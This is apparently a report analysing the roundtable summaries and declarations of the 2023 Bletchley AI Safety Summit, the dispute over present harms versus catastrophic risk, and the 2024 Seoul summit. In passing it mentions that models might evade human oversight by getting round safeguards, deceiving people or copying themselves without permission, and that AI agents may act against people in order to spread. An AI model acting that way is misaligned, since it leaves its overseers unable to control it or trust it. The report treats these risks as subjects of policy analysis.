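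Members of the public from across England took part through the People's Panel on AI. They attended Fringe events, questioned experts and followed the news from Bletchley for a week. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists a global governing body for AI as the first of their recommendations. They also wanted a British system of governance with citizens central to decisions.

Like the summit's summaries, the Fringe's report does not attribute views to organisations. But many of the Fringe's sessions were open to the public and the organisers put recordings online, so anyone can check the report against what the speakers said. Nobody outside government can do that for the roundtables. The Fringe returned for half a day in 2024 to mark the Seoul summit, according to MCTD's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024).

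### The eight chairs and their summaries

The table gives the chair of each roundtable and one point from the summary that the UK government published.

| Subject | Chair | A point from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister | GPT-4 and similar models make attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The benefits of a model are no excuse for rushing its safety tests |
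| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | Restrictions on some frontier development may be suitable |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Governments should include citizens in advisory boards |
| Role of developers | Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary | Company safety policies must improve within "months, not years" |
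| Role of national policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
| Role of the international community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate their research and testing |
| Role of scientists | Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser | AI vendors should have to prove that their products are safe |

No company employee chaired a roundtable, but two members of the host government did. One of them, Donelan, chaired the discussion of safety policies that companies had just published at her government's request, so she had some interest in seeing them described favourably.

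Officials published "key discussion points, themes and emerging issues" instead of the "conclusions from each session" promised in the programme. The new description was more modest and probably more accurate. Because they released the points the same day, they had little time to show a draft to anyone at the tables except the chairs. The chairs also reported back in a livestream that evening, and Computer Weekly's account of it lets readers compare some of their spoken words with the written ones.

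McLean told viewers that she had left inclusivity until last "because it's the most important". The written summary also puts inclusion and the need to hear from the public last, but without her explanation, so a reader would naturally assume that this point is the least important.

### Three claims about loss of control

The summary of Teo's roundtable begins with the limits of AI in 2023. Systems needed a person to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time, and could do little in the real world. Participants expected future models to improve in all three respects. The summary then makes three separate claims about existential risk, which readers can easily confuse.

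The unqualified statement "Current models do not present an existential risk" rests on the models' limits. Those limits were good evidence in 2023, but the claim could hold only as long as they did. In 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* named loss of control among the security concerns that experts were raising, and referred to studies suggesting that AI agents may act against people in order to spread.

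The next claim is that it is "unclear whether we could ever develop systems" that would substantially evade human control. This leaves open whether such systems are possible at all, so people who think they are a fantasy and people who expect them within ten years could both accept it.

The summary then refers to "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Because this includes misuse, the claim is broader than the roundtable's subject. It could be true even if no system ever escapes human control, since an obedient system could still help a person who wants to cause a catastrophe.

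This last wording shifts the burden of proof from people who warn of a danger, who normally bear it, to the sceptics, who cannot prove that machines nobody has built pose no such danger. With the same thin evidence, the drafters could just as truthfully have written that there was insufficient evidence to show that future AI could pose an existential threat. That wording would suggest something different to a minister deciding whether to act.

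McLean's roundtable wanted AI developers to show that their products are safe before selling them, as governments already require of drug makers. There is a reasonable case for this, because if the possible loss is the human species, waiting for proof of danger may mean waiting too long. But a company can only show a regulator test results for a particular model, not for "future frontier AI" in general. The principle therefore works much better as a rule for releasing products than as a reason to rank extinction above other subjects on an agenda.

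The phrase had already appeared in the Government Office for Science's paper on future risks. The roundtable summary omits that paper's remark that many experts considered such a threat very unlikely, and describes the question only as "an active discussion among AI researchers". A delegate may have quoted the paper, or an official may have drawn on it while drafting the summary. Either way, the sentence is weak evidence that the participants reached this judgement independently.

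After the three claims, the summary makes the most striking proposal in any of the eight summaries, "potentially even a pause" in "some aspects of frontier AI development". Such a pause would let people enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. The drafters hedged the proposal heavily, writing that more substantive action "may be suitable" and "may include" restrictions, and limiting the pause to some aspects of development. The summary also notes that a pause would achieve little unless governments could stop "bad actors" from ignoring it.

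### What governments signed

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November and the chair's statement on the whole summit, which Britain published the next day, also cover these topics.

The table compares the UK government's roundtable summaries with its chair's statement and the Declaration. Diplomats had been negotiating the Declaration for weeks before the roundtables met, so they cannot have taken the points from Teo's roundtable and weakened them. Comparing the summaries with the Declaration shows which ideas 28 countries and the European Union were willing to sign. British officials wrote the chair's statement after the summaries had been published, so they could have included any point that is missing from it.

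| Point | Roundtable summary | Chair's statement | Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is a risk | Possible with future models | "Particularly pressing" | "Unintended issues of control" | Kept, and given more urgency in the statement |
| Current models pose no existential risk | Stated without qualification | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Uncontrollable systems may never be possible | "Unclear" | Absent | Capabilities "not fully understood" | Dropped, apart from a general admission of uncertainty |
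| Future AI might pose an existential threat | Not ruled out | "The most extreme risks of all" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Softened |
| Pause in some development | "May be suitable" | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Some decisions should stay with people | Stated | An "infallible off-switch" for critical uses | "Appropriate human oversight" | Softened |
| AI threatens democracy and rights | "Existential threat" | "Urgent threat" | Rights and fairness need attention; democracy absent | Softened |
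| Open models cannot be withdrawn | "Particular concern" | A "debate" about risks and benefits | Absent | Softened, then dropped |

Along with alarming material, the drafters left out the most reassuring sentence, that current models posed no existential risk, and the doubt about whether uncontrollable systems are possible at all. At Teo's roundtable, loss of control was an open question about the future. A day later, in the chair's statement, participants "recognised" it as particularly pressing, along with misuse and leaps in capability. The two positions are compatible, because an uncertain danger may still need urgent research, but a minister who read only the statement would not learn how uncertain the danger was.

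The proposal for a pause does not appear in the chair's statement. The closest idea is that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, so that models would have to pass through "gates" before release. Somebody at the summit even suggested applying this to the models that existed at the time. That would have been a severe measure, but unlike a pause, it would have let companies go on training ever more capable systems. A gate before release comes too late if the danger arises during development, for instance because a system escapes from the laboratory. The statement also mentions testing early in training, which would help with that problem.

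One likely reason the Declaration doesn't mention a pause is that several signatories wanted their own AI industries to grow. The Declaration itself recommends a "pro-innovation" approach. It may also be that nobody proposed including a pause, because officials had settled much of the wording before Teo's table discussed one. No published draft shows which explanation is right.

The published points from the second day's roundtables cover disinformation, upcoming elections, skills and the benefits of AI for health and public services. They do not return to loss of control or the pause either.

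### Democracy and open models

The summary of Schaake's roundtable, on the same page as Teo's carefully worded one, states that "known frontier AI" poses an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. If "existential" means the same thing in both summaries, they contradict each other, because Teo's denies that current models present an existential risk and Schaake's asserts that they do.

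The two roundtables used "existential" differently. Teo's meant a threat to the survival or future of humanity, while Schaake's meant that institutions and rights could be destroyed even if people survived. The second use is reasonable in ordinary English, and it was also a way to claim equal priority at a summit where "existential" had become the strongest word available. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, used the word in a similar way in a speech at the US embassy that day. CSIS quotes her asking whether it is not "existential" for an old man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

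The wording at Schaake's table was also much less cautious. It is in the present tense and has none of the conditions attached to the claim about future AI, even though it comes with no evidence. British officials evidently noticed, because the chair's statement mentions only "suggestions" that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat", and it omits civil rights and fairness from the list. DW's *AI* made a smaller change when it reported discussion of the existential threat that AI "may pose" to democracy.

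The Declaration does not contain the word "democracy". China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries represented, and a warning about threats to democracy would have been awkward for them to sign. The Declaration does refer to human rights, which both governments had accepted in many earlier international texts.

Yi Zeng's roundtable discussed the more technical question of whether developers should release open models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's computers and people use it over the internet. The summary acknowledges that openness helps research and transparency. But once people have copied a dangerous model, the developer cannot take it back or repair every copy, whereas the owner of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it. The summary describes this as of "particular concern" and calls for an open discussion of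 how to balance the benefits and risks.

Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which all had an interest in open models, were on the guest list and probably objected to this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes the debate as contentious, with strong opinions on several sides, but noticed some agreement that a simple choice between open and closed was too crude. CSIS detected a general scepticism of open models in the published points and thought it was aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. The summary from McLean's table includes a request that scientists discuss the matter "but not too heatedly", which suggests that some of the discussion had been heated.

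### What the summaries leave out

Chair's summaries do not name speakers or count how many people agreed, and many of their sentences have "we" as the subject. "We" might mean all 35 people at a table, most of them, or the chair and a few persuasive participants, but readers tend to assume it means everyone. CSIS, for example, wrote that delegates "resolved to define" a set of decisions that AI should never take, but the summary states only that such decisions exist.

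Participants' own accounts fill some of these gaps. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared extinction, optimists such as Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg of Meta, and a middle group that saw many separate and manageable problems. Martin puts himself in the middle group, so his labels are not neutral, but Hogarth also told the delegates that people in the room held a wide range of beliefs about how certain and severe the risks were. The summary from Teo's table describes this as a discussion "among AI researchers", which makes it sound as if the disagreement was outside the room.

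Disagreement about institutions was even harder to detect. Margetts heard people argue for at least eight international organisations to take the lead on AI. The summary from Cuéllar's table says that countries can pursue their priorities "in a range of multilateral fora", the kind of general wording drafters use when several candidates have support and none has been agreed on.

Companies faced sharper criticism than the summaries suggest. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that firms had admitted to making products they did not fully understand. She compared their safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework". She also described companies that wanted more time to test their models before regulation, yet wanted to release them because only ordinary users could test them properly. The summary from Donelan's table credits the companies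 with "significant progress", but says their policies need to improve and cannot replace regulation. The contradiction van Huffelen described does not appear in any of the eight texts, although she did not say at which table she heard it.

Comparing the summaries with the questions set in advance also reveals gaps. Finlay's roundtable was supposed to discuss licensing and open-source models, but its summary mentions neither. Schaake's was supposed to cover election disruption and crime, which are also missing from its summary, even though the chair's statement mentions concern about both. Either the participants spent their time on other things or the drafters left these subjects out. Finlay's account in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* does not show which happened. She recalls a clear wish to avoid a choice between regulation and innovation, or between current and future harms,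 which matches the summary she helped to approve.

Job losses are probably absent from the summaries because participants hardly discussed them, not because a drafter left them out. Schaake recalls in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that they "barely got mentioned at the summit". She also thought the programme left plenty of room for present risks such as discrimination and disinformation, more than the advance publicity had suggested.

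In their accounts, Martin, Margetts, Schaake, Finlay and Kak do not say who raised the pause at Teo's table or how the others responded. One delegate may have suggested it without support from the others, or most of the table may have been in favour.

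## The dispute between present harms and future catastrophe

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, the AI Now Institute and several trade union confederations, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). Cantwell-Corn worked for Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions.

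The letter, which the TUC published in full, combines four objections to the summit's focus on catastrophe:

- Attention to a remote catastrophe takes attention away from harms that people suffer now.
- The focus suits the companies that build the most advanced systems and want to shape the rules for them.
- The evidence for a catastrophe is speculative.
- The people whom AI already harms had little say in the summit.

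These claims need different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others. For example, a company can profit from a warning that is true, and a well-founded fear of catastrophe does not justify excluding trade unions.

The signatories' examples of present harms included an algorithm that dismisses a worker, a lender that judges applicants by postcode, and discredited systems for predicting crime. They argued that dealing with these problems would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

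Critics came from different political camps. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on a website for Conservative supporters, Kuszynski (2023) accepted that AI poses risks to society but called the summit's emphasis on existential risk "a waste of time". A contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) pointed to AI errors that had deprived people of state benefits or, through mistranslated testimony, asylum. The contributor also wrongly thought the summit was looking hundreds of years ahead, when the papers written for it had time horizons of 2025 and 2030.

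Kamala Harris was the most senior politician to press for a wider agenda. In her embassy speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that demand global action. She then asked whether the harm is not also existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with a deepfake, or for the family of a man wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She proposed that safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Using "existential" this way makes the word less precise, but her argument does not depend on it, because wrongful imprisonment is serious even if it is not called existential.

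### The case for a narrow summit

The main reason to act before there is proof is that nobody can reverse an extinction or bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the general risk-management principle that larger possible harms deserve attention at lower probabilities. The paper replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

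Some invented numbers illustrate the principle. If advanced AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone alive, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives. A summit that reduced this chance by one hundredth of its value would save 80,000 lives in expectation, which would justify two days of ministers' time. But if the chance were 1 in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives, and almost any present harm would deserve the time more. The result depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a meeting can reduce that likelihood, and nobody can measure either.

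A calculation like this can also outweigh every other concern. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects to its use in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If even a 1 percent chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, the result outweighs any violation of rights today. The paper adds that the probabilities are only experts' opinions about something that has never happened, unlike the frequencies observed in repeated coin tosses.

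Their point about probabilities also applies to the summit, but their point about future generations applies much less. The example above counts only people alive now, the British government never published a calculation of this kind, and people can support a summit on biological weapons without being longtermists.

Defenders also argue that an international meeting should deal with problems that countries cannot solve alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares Bletchley with climate summits, where governments give global warming priority over habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is strongest if others are handling the local problems. The British government named other forums for present harms, but several of them had weak powers and nobody had clearly taken on the problem of job losses.

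A short agenda also makes agreement easier. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and CSIS, which noted how precisely Britain had defined the summit's scope, judged the event a substantive contribution to AI governance. The gravity of the subject may even have helped attract participants. City A.M.'s *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* quotes a participant in an earlier discussion at the Conservative Party conference, who said that getting people round the table meant telling them "it's about life and death".

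But agreement on a narrow subject can still lack substance. In May 2024, twenty-five leading AI scientists wrote in *Science* that governments were not doing enough to protect people from AI's risks (University of Oxford, 2024). People who shared the summit's priorities could therefore be dissatisfied with its results.

### Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. If so, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

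Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of these steps. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction. Politicians also kept passing laws on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The philosophers concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, is not a neutral party, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

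A critic of Bletchley can make a simpler argument than the refuted one, which depends on fear of extinction causing investment. The critic need only point out that ministers and officials have limited time, so a session on one subject takes the place of a session on another. Much of the published evidence, however, is about the public rather than ministers and officials.

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated different outcomes. In the table, "capability" means how capable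 they thought AI was of causing a harm, "likelihood" means how probable they thought the harm was within ten years, and "impact" means how much they thought it would matter.

If news about catastrophic risks distracts people from immediate harms, those who read it should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses they tested, some of which would look significant by chance.

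| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

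Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies, though only one is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, but half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third provides no evidence about British readers in particular.

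The headlines about existential risk did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

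Reading five headlines is very different from being exposed to months of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister who spends an hour on biological weapons cannot spend that hour on facial recognition.

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an analysis of Google searches, policies and grants from 2023. Its author, who works in AI governance and leans towards the catastrophic-risk side, estimated how searches for 14 related subjects changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation. Searches for copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. The estimates for ten of the 14 subjects were indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that no unmeasured event drove both kinds of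 search, an assumption the author admitted was unrealistic.

The data on grants support the same conclusion. In August 2023, months after the public warnings about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League 1.33 million dollars over three years. Its 2021 grant was 0.57 million dollars over five years. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so this rules out little more than an immediate collapse in funding. However, the author counted the Bletchley programme as weak evidence of crowding out, because three of its four sessions on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

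In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which statements about AI would be most and least likely to move them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four statements drawn at random from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the group most open to it, existential risk ranked only fourth.

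The result is more credible because it was unwelcome to Trippenbach and colleagues, who believe that the existential risk is real and want the public to demand action on AI. It is compatible with a July 2023 poll, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreeing with that statement did not require anyone to give up another priority, whereas the message test did.

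Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after Bletchley, so warnings of extinction are unlikely to have distracted the public. But they point out that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public does not rank an issue highly. That makes the time, money and seats that officials control more important, and neither the headline experiments nor the message test measured those.

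*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

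Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, analysed British policy and found that the government changed its approach to governing AI in response to the idea of a threat to humanity. This change does not prove that officials did less about bias or fraud than they otherwise would have.

Funding figures also don't show whether work on future catastrophe displaces work on present harms, because nobody knows where the money would otherwise have gone. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on aligning AI with human goals. Harris announced in her speech that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

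The claim that warnings of catastrophe make ordinary people care less about present harms has little support. The objection that a focus on catastrophe displaces present harms is much stronger when applied to Bletchley's agenda, because the government deliberately gave most of the sessions on risk to catastrophic harms.

### Whose interests the focus serves

The open letter complained that frontier systems are "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Loi and colleagues explain why warnings about superintelligence might suit those corporations. If AI remains controllable, their profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. The warnings cost them nothing in the near term, whereas a strict rule on discrimination could cost them money this year. Companies can also appear responsible by paying for safety research.

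A claim can be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. Companies have also disagreed about this one. Nick Clegg of Meta and Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, both dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative. Gomez also criticised the focus on existential risk at the summit. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Exaggerating a danger would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians may well regulate more.

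Academics as well as companies issued warnings. A week before the summit, three Turing Award winners were among the academics who signed a letter urging governments and companies to do more for AI safety, according to The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023). Some academics have financial ties to the industry, but most stand to gain far less than a company that sells AI models.

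The interests involved help explain which remedies a summit chooses, but they are weaker evidence of whether the danger is real. Testing a model before release leaves its developer free to decide what to build and why. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that such testing "took up much of the oxygen" at Bletchley, and that the more important question is who decides when, where and how companies develop AI and who benefits. They want societies to treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control, a much larger reform than any government at the summit was considering.

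Ulnicane (2024) makes a related criticism in *Governance fix?*, arguing that policymakers treated generative AI mainly as a matter of managing risks, said little about the technology's purpose, and gave the public a limited role. Ulnicane calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix". Besides Bletchley, the analysis covers the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD's work, two of the bodies to which Britain had referred present harms. A wider list of harms would not answer this criticism, because a government can manage the risk of bias just as technocratically.

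Scott (2026) raises the same objection to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that proposes government-backed management of the most advanced AI. Scott argues that such a system could make a few companies indispensable both for defining the dangers and for writing the rules. Scott adds that this would require no secret agreement, which makes the argument easier to defend than claims that particular donors or advisers controlled the Bletchley agenda.

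The British government, like the companies, stood to benefit from the 2023 summit's focus on future AI systems. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group complained that British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed people to errors and bias. A meeting about benefit claims and policing would have required much more of the government than one about future systems did.

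### Who had a say

Kate Bell of the TUC objected that AI already affects how people work and who gets hired or fired, yet working people were not represented. The guest list supports her objection. The letter's broader claim that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited" was also fair, although some of the industry's critics were invited.

In September, before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued for including the people affected. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* that which harms count as most significant depends on "safety for whom, and from what?" Women suffer most from deepfake pornography, for example, and badly paid workers in poorer countries suffer most from poor conditions in the industry's supply chain. If these people are left out of the discussion, others may overlook the harm or propose a remedy that makes it worse.

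AlgorithmWatch gave two examples in its response to the summit. Workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic and sometimes traumatising text for ChatGPT. In Quilicura, Chile, residents faced the risk that a Google data centre would worsen a drought. Kenya's government attended the summit, but a minister has different interests from a data labeller and may want to attract the companies that employ labellers.

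*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this complaint more sharply, arguing that wealthy parties in the global North worry about future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere. Its example is Kenya, which had serious misinformation campaigns even before large language models existed. The paper questions why existential risk should count as the most important risk, though it does not dismiss it.

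Defenders of the guest list can reply that the venue was small and that a discussion of dangerous pathogens needs specialists. This is a good reason to put biologists in the session on misuse. It is a weaker defence of the guest list for the four sessions on what developers, governments and scientists should do, where a union official would have had plenty to contribute. Defenders can also argue that no group has a special claim to a seat because extinction would affect everybody, but a risk to everybody is a reason for wider representation. Britain's four national academies, which welcomed the progress made at Bletchley, wrote in the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* that the public should be involved "from the outset".

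The objection about exclusion is the strongest of the four because it is valid regardless of how likely a catastrophe is. However, attendance alone would not have changed the agenda. Kak of the AI Now Institute attended on the second day, but that day's published summaries leave out her subject, the power of a few companies.

### Remedies for both kinds of harm

Some of the disagreement would disappear if the same measures reduced both kinds of harm. Davies and Birtwistle argued that safety "need not be a zero-sum game". Testing before release, clearer accountability for companies and public participation would help with many risks. They defined safety to cover accidents, deliberate misuse, harms in the supply chain and damage to social and economic structures. They compared it with safety in medicine, food and air travel, where the word already has a broad meaning.

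In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend on philosophical grounds the view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would say they accept this definition, but in practice they often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which concept of AI safety would best serve the purposes people use it for. The boundaries of a field help determine who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom governments consult.

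They make two main arguments for the wide concept. First, it shows how closely the different kinds of work are related. Methods for examining the inner workings of a model, for instance, could reveal both that it discriminates and that it deceives its users. Second, people could judge each project on its merits, without first sorting it by how severe or distant the harm is. They conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include people who work on social harms as well as people who work on catastrophes.

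A summit host could accept all of this and still choose a narrow agenda. Preventing a harm has more merit if the harm would affect more people, so severity remains a legitimate reason for choosing a topic. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini do rule out treating bias as entirely outside safety. The British government encouraged that view by calling its meeting the "AI Safety Summit" while referring bias to other forums.

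The overlap between remedies also has limits. Davies and Birtwistle stress that the risk from a system depends heavily on where people use it, and that even an old, simple model can do harm in a new setting. Testing the newest model in a laboratory will not show that a council has connected a ten-year-old program to its benefits office. Testers also have to choose what to test for, since the hours they spend on cyberattacks cannot be used to test for discrimination.

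Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe one possible path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies cooperate less, and governments that do not cooperate cannot deal with a global threat. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. However, each step adds uncertainty, so anyone who rejects loss of control as speculative should be equally careful with this path.

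Loi and colleagues doubt that the two sides can cooperate as long as one of them treats extinction as more important by definition than everything else. That may be true of strict longtermists, but not of every government at Bletchley, since the United States was working on both present harms and catastrophic risks at the time. In the speech where she cited deepfakes and wrongful imprisonment, Harris also announced an American AI safety institute that would set standards for testing models.

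### How speculative the catastrophic risks are now

In October 2023, the signatories of the open letter dismissed existential risk as speculation. British officials would have agreed in part, since their own discussion paper called loss of control hypothetical. Several concerns among those who emphasized present harms were also hypothetical. Davies and Birtwistle listed mass unemployment alongside existential risk among the harms that were difficult or impossible to prove, whereas bias was well documented.

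The evidence has since changed more for some threats than for others. AI-aided cyberattacks are no longer speculative, now that a state-sponsored group has used AI for most of the work in an espionage campaign. They were never a good example of a distant danger. Even a House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated counted cyberattacks among the near-term risks, along with disinformation and terrorist content.

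Biological weapons remain an intermediate case, because the evidence that AI helps novices is strong for computer work but inconclusive for laboratory work. The incidents of July 2026 support concern about badly behaved AI agents more strongly than a forecast that people will permanently lose control of AI.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction are still extrapolations. More incidents can better inform experts' estimates, but there will never be past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so Loi and colleagues' complaint about false precision still applies to any exact figure. A summit host today has less need of such a figure, because attacks that have already occurred are reason enough for a session on cyberattacks or AI agents, even for a minister who thinks extinction is fantasy.

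The list of present harms has changed too. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the American public hardly searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The 2023 open letter did not mention this danger, and the closest the Bletchley programme came was a reference to online safety.

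## How the agenda changed from Seoul to Geneva

The threats that Britain had chosen stayed on the agenda for one more summit. After that, each host put its own concerns first, and governments stopped naming those threats in the texts they signed. The declaration they endorsed in February 2026 does not contain the word "risk".

### Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists their three priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity (a fair share for everyone in AI's opportunities and benefits). Delegates had much less time for discussion than at Bletchley. On the first day, a small group of leaders spoke by video, and some company heads reported on what they had done since November. On the second day, ministers met in person for two sessions, according to the programme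 in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The first session was about safety and drew on the interim International AI Safety Report and the work of the new AI safety institutes. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, effects on the labour market, mass-produced misinformation and bias. Britain had referred misinformation, bias and automation to other forums eight months earlier, but it now co-hosted a ministerial session on all three, probably because it shared the chair with a government that wanted a wider agenda.

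The wider programme had little effect on what governments signed. They agreed a leaders' declaration, an annex on cooperation in safety science and a longer ministerial statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three. None of them contains the words "bias" or "misinformation", and they mention work mainly in connection with productivity and retraining.

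The ministers were more specific about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley signatories had been. They recognised that a frontier model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or acquiring chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Testers can look for these behaviours, whereas the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" is too vague to measure. The ministers kept Britain's limit to non-state actors but dropped cyberattacks, which had been one of the main examples of misuse at Bletchley. The text does not explain why.

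The ministers also planned to develop thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. For example, a threshold would establish in advance whether a model's risk counts as severe if it doubles the share of novices who can complete one step in making a pathogen. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The countries hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

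Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the Union signed the ministerial statement. The Independent and MLex (2024) both reported that Chinese officials took part in the talks but China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministerial statement either, while Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley, did. In its press release, the British government welcomed China's participation but did not explain why China had not signed. The reason may have had nothing to do with the thresholds, but Seoul was the first summit where governments tried to turn the general language of the Bletchley declaration, which China had signed, into something measurable.

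### Paris widens the agenda

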